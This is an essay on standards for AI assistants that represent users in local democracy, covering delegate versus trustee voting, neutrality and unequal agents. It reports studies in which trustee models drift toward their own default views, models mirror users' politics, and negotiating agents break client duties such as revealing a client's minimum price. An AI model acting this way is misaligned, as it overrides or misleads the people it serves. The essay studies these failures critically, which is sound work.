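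| Standard | How the assistant should vote | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's present opinion | Yes | Ask him |
| His opinion after reflection | No if the drive matters most to him; yes if he finds that he cares more about a quieter street | Give him the report and time to think, then ask him |
| His long-term interests | No if the measure is time and money; perhaps yes if it is health | Follow what happens to him, after deciding what counts as doing well |

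The opinions Ben would hold after reflection still depend on what he cares about, but his long-term interests may not, because someone else could choose how to measure them. An assistant that votes no to save him ten minutes a day might be right that this would save him time but wrong about what he would choose.

### What happens when an AI acts as a trustee

*From Delegates to Trustees* tests what happens when AI models pursue people's long-term interests instead of predicting their votes. The researchers had GPT-4o write profiles of 100 varied American voters, and had four models vote on 15 policies on behalf of each voter. Ten of the policies are contested, and experts largely agree on the other five.

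As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be after a yes vote and after a no vote, in each of the next six five-year periods. One version of the trustee then combined the six scores:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for the last five, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee voted for whichever option had the higher total. Another version used just two scores, one for the short term and one for the long term.

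The choice of α can decide the vote. Suppose closing the street would be disruptive at first but pleasant later. The model gives Ben scores of 30, 40, 60, 70, 70 and 70 over six periods if the street closes, and 50 in every period if it stays open. If α is 1, closing wins by 340 to 300. If α is 0.5, keeping the street open wins by about 98 to 80. Ben could reasonably choose either value, so a designer who sets α for him is deciding how patient he should be.

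The researchers also recorded each model's default, the vote it gave when they asked what would benefit society and provided no profile. On contested policies, these defaults tended to be liberal. Delegate votes on these policies matched the default 57% to 65% of the time, depending on the model. Trustees that gave most weight to the long term matched it 72% to 83% of the time. Average support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%.

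The effect was much greater for some voters than for others:

| Voter profiles | Delegate votes that matched the default | Trustee votes that matched the default |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 19% | 62% |
| Independent | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The gap between Republican and Democratic profiles shrank from 73 points to 24, so the trustees made people with different politics vote more alike. The researchers describe this as bias. Agreement with the model's default doesn't rule out that the trustees correctly identified interests Republican voters overlook, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's interests so often matched what the model already favoured.

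The trustees also moved towards expert opinion. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and on the five policies with an expert consensus, Republican profiles' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. This may be a benefit of better judgement about the evidence, or the trustees may have been following the default again, since every model's default already agreed with the experts on all five policies. Testing them on a question where the default and the experts disagree would help to separate the two explanations.

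An AI wrote the profiles, so no real voter could say whether the trustee had served them well. The four models are also old by 2026 standards, but the larger model from each company shifted further towards its default than the smaller one, which gives some reason to doubt that more capable models would avoid the problem.

### Voting as shareholders would with more time

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes a middle course between copying people's present opinions and deciding what is good for them. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf. When the investment company Vanguard let small investors choose a voting policy in a pilot programme, only 2% of those eligible took part. The researchers suggest giving each investor an AI proxy that learns their preferences from questions and interviews. As models improve, the proxy could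 predict how the investor would vote if they had much more time, knowledge and resources.

One of the researchers' criteria for a good system is "preference quality", which means that votes should reflect what investors would think after learning about a proposal and reasoning through it. Another is fidelity, which means capturing and carrying out investors' preferences accurately. The two can conflict, because an investor who opposes a climate proposal today might support it after a week of study, and the proxy can't vote both ways. The researchers connect their idea to extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI should follow the choices people would make if they were more informed, rational or experienced.

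The fund would estimate each investor's probability of supporting a proposal, then weight it by the amount they had invested. It could first round each probability to a yes or no, or add up the weighted probabilities without rounding. If every investor had a 55% chance of supporting a proposal, rounding would produce unanimous support, while adding the probabilities would produce 55%. Rounding therefore hides the uncertainty in the estimates, which matters a lot if investors' views are unsettled or the proxies have little information about them.

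A fund can easily check whether a proxy predicts an investor's present vote, but checking whether it predicts what the investor would think after a week of study is harder. An investor assembly, an alternative the researchers discuss, could help. About 150 randomly chosen shareholders would learn about the issues and discuss them before drafting guidelines for the fund. Before the assembly met, proxies could predict the members' final votes, and the fund could later compare the predictions with the results. The researchers leave open whether AI can reproduce what happens when people deliberate together.

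### Whether idealised views are still the user's own

Pluralists can argue that idealised views still belong to the user. The prediction starts from what each person cares about, so two people with the same information can get different votes. It also respects the wishes of someone like Ben. People often ask a well-informed friend what they would choose if they knew more, and they can follow the answer without giving up their own values.

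Supporters of the substantive position can reply that the result depends largely on the conditions of the idealisation. Someone has to decide what the imagined Ben reads, how long he thinks, whom he argues with and what counts as rational. Changing any of these could change his predicted vote without any change in the real Ben's opinions. If enough information and reasoning led everybody to the same answer, the standard would be fixed in practice. Supporters can argue that defending that answer openly would then be more honest than attributing it to Ben.

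The reply is strong against a standard based on long-term interests, because if a designer decides that health and income are what matter, the test no longer depends on what Ben wants and becomes a version of the substantive position. The reply is weaker against a standard based on opinions after reflection, provided that different values still lead to different votes. A designer could check this by testing the assistant on two users who differ only in how much they value a quiet street. The trustee models preserved some differences between Republican and Democratic profiles, but far fewer than the delegate models did.

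Idealising users' views, by working out what each would want if better informed, can give different results for different users, but it is user-relative only for those who want it, as Ben does. Ana told her assistant to vote as she says. If it votes as a better-informed Ana would, the vote may be based on her values, but the assistant is imposing an idea of representation that she rejected.

Ben also needs a way to reject the result. Suppose the assistant predicts that he would oppose the closure if he read the traffic report, but he then reads it himself and still supports the closure. His answer is better evidence of his considered view than the prediction was, so the assistant can't justify voting no by appealing to what he would think. If he had changed his mind after the assistant explained the report to him, that would be weaker evidence, since users can drift towards their agents'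 views.

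## Effects on other people and on public debate

The town could be worse off even if every assistant has learned its user's views correctly and every user is pleased with it. Supporters and opponents of the closure might arrive at the council meeting with different accounts of the same traffic report. Some residents might get a worse bargain than their neighbours without knowing it. If Carl's campaign succeeds, the recent arrivals will lose the vote.

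### Different answers to the same question

Language models' answers on political topics tend to shift towards the politics of the person asking. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call this ideological mimicry. They measured it in ten models on ten contentious topics from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

Their test, POLI-SHIFT, signals a user's politics in three ways. Some pairs of questions differ only in loaded wording, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Others build in opposing assumptions, for example that immigration puts pressure on public services or that it helps the economy grow. The third version keeps the question the same but puts a short biography of the user before it. The researchers placed each answer on a five-point scale, where one point separates a neutral answer from mild support.

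| Signal | Average gap between opposing versions |
|---|---|
| Loaded wording | 0.74 points |
| Built-in assumption | 1.14 points |
| Biography that calls the user liberal or conservative | 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model |

Changing the wording sometimes reversed which side a model supported. This happened in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models that anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. The rates fell to 9.8% and 1.2% when models wrote free answers, which is closer to how people use them than picking an option. A user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the questions that came with a biography, and it failed more often when the user was conservative.

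The models probably changed their position by less than the 1.14-point gap suggests. Somebody can believe both that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy, so a model that agrees with each statement in turn hasn't necessarily changed its view of immigration policy. The biographies are better evidence, but they state the user's ideology outright, which few real users do. Princeton researchers found a small shift in real ChatGPT accounts. Although they used a different scale, their result suggests that mimicry may be weaker in ordinary use than in POLI-SHIFT.

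### Tone, evidence and facts

It matters which part of an answer changes from one user to another. Suppose the traffic report predicts that closing the main street would cut accidents by 30% and shop takings by 10%. An assistant might speak more warmly to Ana than to a shopkeeper, begin with the accidents for her and the takings for him, or tell her that the closure is a good idea and him that it is a bad one. It might also give them different numbers, which is the only one of these changes that requires telling someone something false.

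*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) separates a model's warmth and deference from its willingness to adopt the user's beliefs. Nine models answered questions with and without a description of an invented user's background and personality. Another model compared the two answers. If the description had no effect, the comparing model would pick the personalised answer half the time.

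| Task | Personalised answer was more validating | Personalised answer gave more ground to the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 27% |
| Deciding who was at fault in a quarrel | 64% | 51% |
| Debate | Not scored | 70% |

When models had information about a user, their advice was kinder but also more likely to challenge how the user described the problem. In debates, they became more open to the user's position. Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates in which one model played both sides. Information about the opponent's traits didn't make the model change sides significantly more often, but it changed sides more often when the opponent argued from personal experience. On factual exam questions, personalisation did not systematically make models more likely to give in.

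This suggests an assistant could know Ana well and still tell her things she doesn't want to hear, as long as its job is to advise her. The evidence is limited because the users were simulated, the descriptions contained no political views, and the models are now old.

Changing the evidence an AI system cites falls between changing its tone and changing its facts. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports that when six models had a stored memory that the user was a Republican, the first three sources they cited shifted to the right. The shift was about as large as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. Tested individually, only two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, showed a statistically significant shift. A memory that the user was a Democrat had a smaller effect, perhaps because the sources already leaned left.

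None of this shows that chatbots tell liberals and conservatives different facts. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues scored the positions that models took, and two answers can differ by a whole point without either containing an error. But accurate answers can still divide a town if they emphasize different things. If Ana has read mainly about accidents and the shopkeeper mainly about shop takings, each may think at the council meeting that the other is ignoring the report's main finding. Checking each answer against its own user's views would not reveal this problem.

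Pluralists can reply that people chose partisan newspapers long before chatbots existed and would also choose partisan chatbots. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives chose the chatbot that matched their politics when offered a left-leaning and a right-leaning one. Requiring each chatbot to give all its users the same answer would not stop people from choosing chatbots that share their politics.

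The newspaper comparison fits users who have chosen a slant, but it fits mimicry less well, because a person who writes "illegal immigrants" is describing a group of people and hasn't asked for a different answer. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's answers also varied with political views it had inferred from statements on unrelated topics. A pluralist has good reason to object, since many users want to know what is true, and an answer slanted towards their politics fails by their own standard.

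Some users knowingly prefer one-sided answers. An assistant could give everyone the same main findings first and then argue as its user wishes. Users would probably be only slightly less satisfied, because balanced answers lost little approval on average.

Researchers have measured differences in what the models write, but the damage to public debate is still a prediction. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not test how reading such answers affects people, or compare chatbots with social media and other personalised sources.

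### Better and worse agents

Users can also get unequal service even when every agent tries to do what its user wants. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what prices, and Anthropic gave each agent a budget of $100. The agents then bargained with one another for a week without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals the employees honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

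Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time and told participants only at the end which one was real and how they differed. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each about a fifth of the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented its owner and $38 when Haiku did.

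The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with individual deals made by Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The evidence on whether people noticed the difference is weaker than the evidence on prices. In the mixed markets, 28 of the people surveyed had Opus once and Haiku once. Seventeen ranked their Opus results higher, and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. With so few people, a standard test could distinguish a preference for Opus from chance only if at least 20 had shared it, so some may have noticed without the test detecting it. They were also volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues.

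Even a very large survey could miss this kind of inequality. Suppose Ana and Ben own identical bicycles and would each accept $35. Ana's agent sells hers for $65, and Ben's sells his for $38. Both are glad to have beaten their minimum and rate their agents 9 out of 10. The ratings don't show the $27 gap because nobody asked either owner about the other's sale. An auditor could find it by comparing what similar users got, or by repeating the negotiation with a different model, as Anthropic did.

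Ben couldn't have fixed the problem by giving better instructions. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more for each item, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic allowed for this, the instruction made no significant difference. In *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled experiment, employees' agents exchanged books. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times, and again the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

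### From prices to politics

These experiments measured bargains over bicycles and books, but it is reasonable to predict that unequal agents would also produce unequal political influence. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three kinds of gap: whether people have an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. The number of agents matters little in an election that counts one vote per person, but it could matter a great deal in a public consultation, where a property company with a thousand agents could send so many submissions that the residents' go unnoticed.

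Agents could also reduce existing inequality. Sharp and colleagues suggest that agents could fill in forms and pursue benefits for people who now struggle with the paperwork. They could also draft policy proposals for citizens' groups. If the town's poorer residents have never had anyone to argue for them, even a mediocre agent might improve their position.

The pluralist can answer the bicycle example and still judge the agent by the user's own standard. If Ben wanted the best price he could get, his agent failed him by that standard, whatever rating he gave it.

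Judging each agent by its user's views doesn't settle cases where one user's gain is another's loss. If Ana sells her bicycle to Ben, she wants a high price and he wants a low one, so their agents can't both succeed completely. A requirement that the agents be equally capable, or that the price be fair to both, doesn't follow from what either of them wants.

Societies already accept that rich people get better lawyers and financial advisers, and Sharp and colleagues ask whether the rule for agents should be stricter. They discuss "universal basic agency", under which everyone would have an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people had better ones. A pluralist could easily accept this, since it governs who gets an agent and leaves users to decide what the agent should do.

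Guaranteeing everyone an agent of some minimum quality works well for benefit forms, where one person's success doesn't make another's harder. It works less well when agents compete. If shopkeepers and residents are bargaining over how many loading bays to keep, the side with the weaker agent may lose even if that agent is well above the minimum.

### Why an agreement proves little

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that an agreement between the two sides' agents is evidence that both were well represented, as a council might assume. The paper introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and private sales. In each, an AI agent acts for a simulated client against a scripted opponent.

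The test takes its requirements from the law that governs human agents. To succeed, an agent must reach a deal within its client's limits, or walk away if no such deal exists. It must also ask permission where the client requires it and keep the client's secrets. Liu calls this faithful success. The rate of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75% across 17 models. A simple program with hand-written rules reached 92%, so most of the scenarios were solvable.

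Of the agreements the models reached, 48% broke at least one of these duties. In one case, an internet company offered a $140 credit to a client who would accept no less than $145. Her agent asked for $165, but added that the client would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145. The company then paid exactly $145. Because the client got a deal she had said she would accept, she would have no reason to suspect that her agent had weakened her bargaining position by revealing her minimum, unless she read the messages.

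Liu tested only models that anyone can download, with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the 48% figure is not a forecast for the best current systems. The scripted opponent also exploited every mistake, which real opponents often fail to do. Models that reached more agreements tended to have more faithful successes, so the agreement rate is a fair guide to which model is better, though it is little help in judging whether any particular agreement is good.

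The same kind of mistake could distort a political compromise. Suppose the shopkeepers' agent reveals that they would tolerate a weekend closure. The other side offers that, and the council records a unanimous agreement. The council would need to know what the agent disclosed, and whether the shopkeepers had authorised it to settle, before treating the result as their considered consent.

### What Carl's assistant owes to recent arrivals

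Ben can at least check his agent's work. Carl's assistant doesn't represent the recent arrivals, and they can't check what it does, so the safeguards that protect Carl don't protect them.

The argument that the recent arrivals still have a claim on how the assistant behaves is that they could lose the right to vote. A resident who loses a dispute about parking permits can vote for a different council next year, but people who lose the right to vote also lose their ordinary means of getting it back. The assistant may make that loss more likely because it can write a different message for every household overnight, which Carl could not do alone. It seems reasonable for people whose basic political standing is at risk to demand limits on a powerful system they have no say over.

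This claim supports a fairly modest demand that Carl's assistant tell no lies to the recent arrivals or about them, and that they get a real opportunity to answer. It doesn't require the assistant to argue for them or give them a veto over Carl's speech. The democratic minimum already includes part of this demand. Lazar and Manuali's doubt about rules that the losers have no reason to accept also lends it some support.

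The main counterargument is that an assistant is like an advocate. A defence lawyer presents only the accused person's side, and a party's campaign team doesn't have to make its rivals' case. This partiality doesn't wrong the other side, because someone else argues the opposing case and a court or an electorate decides. If Carl's assistant had to be fair to everyone, he would be the only person whose advocate also worked for his opponents.

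A principle of delegation supports this reply. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that people who are entitled to use an online service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. The agent needs no new right, because it is exercising one its user already has. They were writing about access to websites, but the principle extends to speech. If Carl may argue for restricting the vote, his assistant may help him do it, but it may not do anything Carl may not do himself, such as pose as forty worried residents.

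The principle is less helpful when an agent acts on a scale no person could match. Carl has a right to write to his neighbours, but that right developed when writing to 5,000 of them individually would have taken months. Pattison and colleagues recognise that agents can do things no human could, and point out that developers can restrict them to tasks their users would be able and entitled to do themselves. A town that applied this restriction to political messages would give up some useful help to keep campaigns on a human scale.

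### The institution that the advocate needs

A lawyer's partiality is acceptable largely because of the court around it, and the town has no close equivalent.

| In a fair court | In the town's debate |
|---|---|
| The other side has a competent advocate | Recent arrivals may have no assistant, or a weaker one |
| The judge or jury hears both cases | Residents may hear mainly from assistants that lean towards their own views |
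| Lawyers may not lie to the court, and judges can punish them | Nobody may see what an assistant writes to individual residents |
| The losing side can usually appeal | Losing the vote would weaken the recent arrivals in every later dispute |

So ideological mimicry and unequal agents both weaken Carl's defence, even if neither is his fault. Pluralists can fairly object that ordinary elections don't meet these conditions either, since rich candidates outspend poor ones and many voters hear only one side, yet nobody concludes that campaigners must stop being partisan. The comparison with a court therefore can't justify requiring only AI assistants to be impartial. But it can show that the case for letting them be partisan weakens as these conditions get worse, and strengthens if cheap assistants give the recent arrivals an advocate they never had.

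For some tasks, it is fairly clear which institution could take the court's role. If assistants send submissions to a council's public consultation, the council receives them all and can set rules for them. It could require each assistant to name the person it acts for, as Pattison and colleagues propose for agents on websites, and accept only one submission per person. It could then hold a hearing where each side answers the other. Recent arrivals who had no assistant could use a public one, an option that Sharp and colleagues raise for citizens generally. They might not trust an assistant run by the council that was considering whether to take away their vote, so an independent body would have to provide it.

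Private persuasion is harder to supervise. When Carl gives a speech or prints a leaflet, the recent arrivals can find out what he said and reply. If his assistant sends 5,000 residents 5,000 different messages, the recent arrivals can't answer arguments they never see, however good their own advocate is. The town could require campaigns to publish these messages in an archive, but replies would come late and might not reach the people who read the originals. The town would also have to decide what counts as a campaign, since an assistant can make the same case to its own user in an ordinary conversation about the news.

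This kind of harm has so far only been predicted. Project Deal measured what people with better agents gained at other participants' expense, but everyone in its markets had an agent and had agreed to take part. To test the danger to recent arrivals, a study would have to follow people who had no agent and had not agreed to take part, and record whether they were still heard once their neighbours' assistants began to argue.

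## What each standard costs in neutrality

If the town sets rules for its residents' assistants, someone will complain that the rules favour one side, and the recent arrivals can make the same complaint if it sets none. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can escape such complaints entirely. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. Two of these, uniform and reflective neutrality, are directly relevant to AI representatives.

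### Uniform and reflective neutrality

Write M for the AI system, x for the question, and K and L for two sets of background information, such as the politics of two users. M(x|K) is the system's answer to x when it has the information K. A system has uniform neutrality if

M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L)

so that its answer is roughly the same whichever set it has. K and L can also describe topics. For example, the system should express similar sentiment about Donald Trump and Barack Obama when users ask how it feels about them.

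Reflective neutrality follows a different rule. For every user U with leaning j, the designer provides a model M with the same leaning:

for all Uⱼ, use Mⱼ

The name comes from therapists' practice of repeating a patient's thought in order to stay neutral.

Suppose Ana wants the town to close its main street to cars and a shopkeeper opposes the closure. A system that tells both of them the town should close the street has uniform neutrality, even though it takes a side. A system that tells Ana yes and the shopkeeper no has reflective neutrality. No system can have both when its users disagree, because it can't give everyone the same answer and also give each user the answer they agree with.

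The conflict is smaller when users put their views into the request. If Ana writes "Make the case for closing the street", her view is part of the request x, and uniform neutrality requires only that anyone who sends the same request gets the same help. An assistant can therefore argue for its user without guessing the user's politics. Voting proxies, however, all receive the same ballot question and get their owners' views only from background information. Uniform neutrality would make them all vote the same way, which would defeat their purpose.

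Fisher and colleagues credit both kinds of neutrality with usefulness and clarity, uniform neutrality with safety and fairness, and reflective neutrality with giving users control. These are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements. They use fairness, which they define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints, to assess how close a system comes to true neutrality, so by their own test reflective neutrality is a poor approximation. Reflective neutrality is easier to defend as neutrality between users. In a town where 70 residents support the closure and 30 oppose it, a reflective system might write 70 speeches for it and 30 against, without serving any resident worse than another.

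### Whether neutrality is impossible

Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* distinguishes three objections to neutrality: that it is incoherent, infeasible or unattractive. Fisher and colleagues make versions of all three. They call neutrality infeasible in AI because training data and human raters have biases, and because a system whose answers vary at random can be neutral on average but biased in a particular answer. Developers could reduce these problems without eliminating them. The researchers also doubt that neutrality is always attractive, since many people prefer models that agree with them and balance can mean including poor information, but these concerns don't show that neutrality is impossible.

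Their more ambitious, theoretical argument is that neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility, and that the political centre is a position like any other. Both points are correct, but they show only that nothing can be neutral between everything at once. A football referee favours playing by the rules and can still be neutral between the teams. Similarly, an assistant that favours argument over rioting is still neutral between supporters and opponents of the closure if it helps them equally.

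Fisher and colleagues add that taking no action favours the stronger side. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, discusses an example that Raz took from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two quarrelling children each ask their father for support. The older and stronger child will win whether he stays out of it or helps both equally. Similarly, if every assistant refused to write about the street, a rich shopkeepers' association could still hire a public relations firm. Raz concluded that neutrality can be unfair, not that the father fails to be neutral. On his view, a designer might be neutral between two sides and still have a good reason to help the weaker one.

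Raz also argued that whether someone is neutral depends on a baseline. When Somalia and Ethiopia were at war, Uruguay had no relations with either. If it could have supplied something that only one of them lacked, withholding it could count as staying neutral or as hindering that side, depending on the baseline. Raz saw no rational grounds for choosing one baseline over another. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the warring countries already had reasonable expectations about who would supply them, so Uruguay hindered neither by staying out. Iwasa objects that reasonable expectations differ with people's assumptions. Expectations about AI also change quickly. Ten years ago, no campaign expected a machine to write its leaflets, but a small group that relies on free help today would lose a great deal if assistants stopped providing it.

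Fisher and colleagues cite Raz to support approximating neutrality, while Iwasa reads him as denying that a state can even approximate it. These positions are easier to reconcile than they appear, because neutrality can come in degrees once someone has chosen the sides, the baseline and how to measure the difference. Without those choices, nobody can tell which of two systems is closer to neutral.

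In Iwasa's example, two citizens want −4 and 6 units of a good, so the state can be neutral by providing 1, which is 5 away from each. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, providing 1 favours that citizen, and no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa says the state could approach neutrality by providing 1,000, which suits nobody. The distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999. This is more neutral than providing 1 if we compare the distances as ratios, but less neutral if we subtract them, because the largest difference rises from 5 to 10. Maximum equal approval avoids such absurd choices because it considers only answers on the Pareto frontier.

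Averages can also make a system look more neutral than it is. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with US legislators, judges and voters. They found that the models appeared moderate because their strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. On a scale from −3 to +3, a model that scores −3 on immigration and +3 on taxes averages zero, but a user who asks only about immigration gets a partisan answer.

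### Neutral reasons

Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality of justification may survive their argument. This kind of neutrality concerns the reasons given for a political principle, and it rules out any claim that one idea of the good life is better than others. A rule against telling recent arrivals the wrong polling day obstructs Carl, but its supporters can defend it on the grounds that nobody should lose a vote through fraud, without saying that his way of life is worse than theirs.

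This is another reason to keep a democratic standard thin. Suppose a designer requires every assistant to develop its user's political judgement on the grounds that taking part in politics is part of a good life. That reason is not neutral between Ana and someone who would rather spend the time gardening. The designer could justify the same requirement neutrally as a way to protect other people from badly informed votes, but would then need evidence that it does so.

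Even neutral justification has to start from some commitment. Iwasa cites the legal scholar Michael Perry, who argued that defending neutral politics means favouring it over rivals such as theocracy. Patten accepts this in *Liberal Neutrality* but denies that it is a problem. He calls neutrality a "downstream" value, which people adopt because of other values that they don't claim are neutral. For instance, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. Patten bases the state's neutrality on giving people a fair opportunity to determine their own lives.

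Patten objects instead that neutral reasons can support policies that plainly take sides. A government might give the majority's church official status because it expects this to increase public trust in the state, without judging whether the religion is true. A company might make its assistant praise the governing party because it expects fewer quarrels among users. Neither reason depends on ranking ideas of the good life, so checking only the reasons would miss the favouritism.

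Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival ideas of the good life equally. For AI assistants, this could mean giving equally good help with equivalent requests. A designer could test this by asking an assistant to write one speech for closing the street and another against it, then comparing their quality.

Equal treatment can have unequal effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality usually mention neutrality of effects only to set it aside. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that the philosopher John Rawls thought it futile for a state to try to counteract all its influence on people's views. Fisher and colleagues add that consequences are uncertain and therefore hard to evaluate.

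Some effects of AI systems are easier to measure than this suggests. In a randomised experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, models instructed to argue one side shifted voters' attitudes by more than 10 percentage points relative to models without such instructions, which had no detectable persuasive effect. A designer could use the same method to check whether an assistant's speeches for and against the closure are equally persuasive. It would not reveal every effect on the town, such as who stops going to council meetings.

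### What a fixed democratic standard takes sides on

A fixed democratic standard can be neutral between closing the street and leaving it open, because assistants for both sides face the same test, but it can't be neutral between ideas of democracy. A thick standard favours democrats who value participation and disadvantages those who think it is enough to choose leaders at elections. Dovi accepts this kind of lost neutrality when she denies that respecting citizens' preferences requires neutrality between standards for representatives. A thin standard is more neutral because it leaves out most of what democrats disagree about.

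Even tests that researchers design to approximate neutrality include some fixed commitments. Fisher and colleagues labelled certain questions as needing a direct answer instead of a range of views, including 48 based on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o answered 65% of these directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8% directly and gave a range of views on 69%. Both models are old, and the researchers call their labels subjective. But the declaration includes the right to universal and equal suffrage, so a designer who applied the labels consistently would want an assistant to support that right, even if Carl asked for both sides.

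A fixed democratic standard is also biased against users who reject democracy. Suppose a resident thinks appointed experts should run the town. If the standard covers only an assistant's conduct, the assistant can argue for that and must refuse only things like fraud. The resident loses little in practice, though the standard still comes from a system of government he rejects.

Patten argues that the state has no reason to be neutral towards ideas that reject the value its neutrality is based on. Someone who demands respect for his own self-determination while trying to deny it to others contradicts himself. This is a good reply to Carl if he complains that the town is biased against him. It doesn't refute the believer in expert rule, who may be willing to give up his own vote too and isn't asking for neutrality. Supporters of the standard have to defend democracy to answer him.

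### Dora and representation as a private service

A user-relative standard doesn't require users to accept anyone else's idea of democracy. Ana can have a delegate, Ben can have a trustee, and the believer in expert rule can have an assistant that defers to experts. However, Iwasa notes that Raz distinguished two things a state might be neutral about: people's chances of pursuing the ideals they have, and the likelihood that they will adopt one ideal rather than another. An assistant that reflects each user's leaning may do well on the first but badly on the second, because it strengthens the views people already hold.

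*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes a related criticism of mirroring, arguing that when a user says something contested, an AI system should not hide the disagreement by agreeing. If the system later changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it did so for a reason or to please them. Pluralists can accept this for users who want a challenge, such as the two Stanford students who asked their agents to argue with them. An assistant judged by its user's idea of representation doesn't always have to repeat the user's opinions.

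Dora presents a harder problem, because she thinks every assistant in town must give opponents a fair hearing. Her argument against the pluralist's claim to neutrality draws two conclusions from three premises:

1. A standard is neutral between two ideas of good representation only if it applies each of them to all the assistants it is about.
2. Ana's idea is about her own assistant, and Dora's is about every assistant in town.
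3. A user-relative standard judges each assistant only by its own user's idea.
4. So it applies Ana's idea to every assistant that idea is about, but applies Dora's only to Dora's assistant.
5. So a user-relative standard is not neutral between Ana's idea and Dora's.

If the town has 100 assistants, the per-user standard gives Dora what she wants from one of them and ignores her view of the other 99. It treats representation as a private service, like a haircut, where other customers' choices are none of her business. Dora thinks representation is closer to a public office, so applying her view only to her own assistant amounts to rejecting it.

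The argument doesn't show that Dora should get her way. If the town applied her rule to everyone, Ana's assistant would have to give opponents a hearing that Ana doesn't want. That wouldn't be neutral either, under the first premise. No standard can fully satisfy both ideas, so pluralists must either find a fault in the argument or stop claiming that their standard is neutral between the two.

They might say that Dora's wish shouldn't count. BLTC Research's *Preference* describes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, about what I do or get, and external preferences, about what other people do or get. Dworkin held that equal respect requires considering only personal preferences, partly to avoid double counting. If Dora's wish helped set the standard for Carl's assistant as well as her own, she would have a say in two assistants, and Carl would have to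 share control of his.

Dora can reply that her claim is about what citizens owe one another. An objection to ballot stuffing is also a view about what other people do, and nobody discounts it for that reason. Carl's wish to take the vote from recent arrivals is an external preference too, so ignoring all external preferences would exclude his policy along with her rule. Pluralists could ignore only external preferences about representation, but they would need a reason for that restriction. The obvious reason is that representation is a private matter, which Dora denies.

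A better reply rejects the first premise. A library that lets each reader borrow one book treats its readers equally, even if one of them wants nobody to borrow a certain novel. Likewise, giving every user control of one assistant is a form of equal treatment, and Dora is dissatisfied only because she wants a say in the other 99. Hardly any defenders of neutrality promise equal effects.

The reply shows that a user-relative standard can be neutral between users. Whether that is the right kind of neutrality depends on how much assistants affect other people. If Ana's assistant only votes as she says, giving each user control of one assistant seems fair. But if Carl's assistant sends 5,000 private messages about the recent arrivals, neutrality between users leaves out some of the people with the most to lose, because some of the arrivals have no assistant.

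Pluralists can also admit that their standard takes sides and defend it anyway, as liberals do with religious freedom. In *Neutrality of Law Towards Religion*, Sadurski (1990) treats it as uncontroversial that a democratic state should regard religion as "essentially a private matter". A believer who thinks the whole town should rest on the Sabbath is free to rest, but can't make the neighbours do so. Few people think this limit is a good objection to religious freedom. Pluralists could similarly say that private control of representation is worth having despite the disadvantage to Dora.

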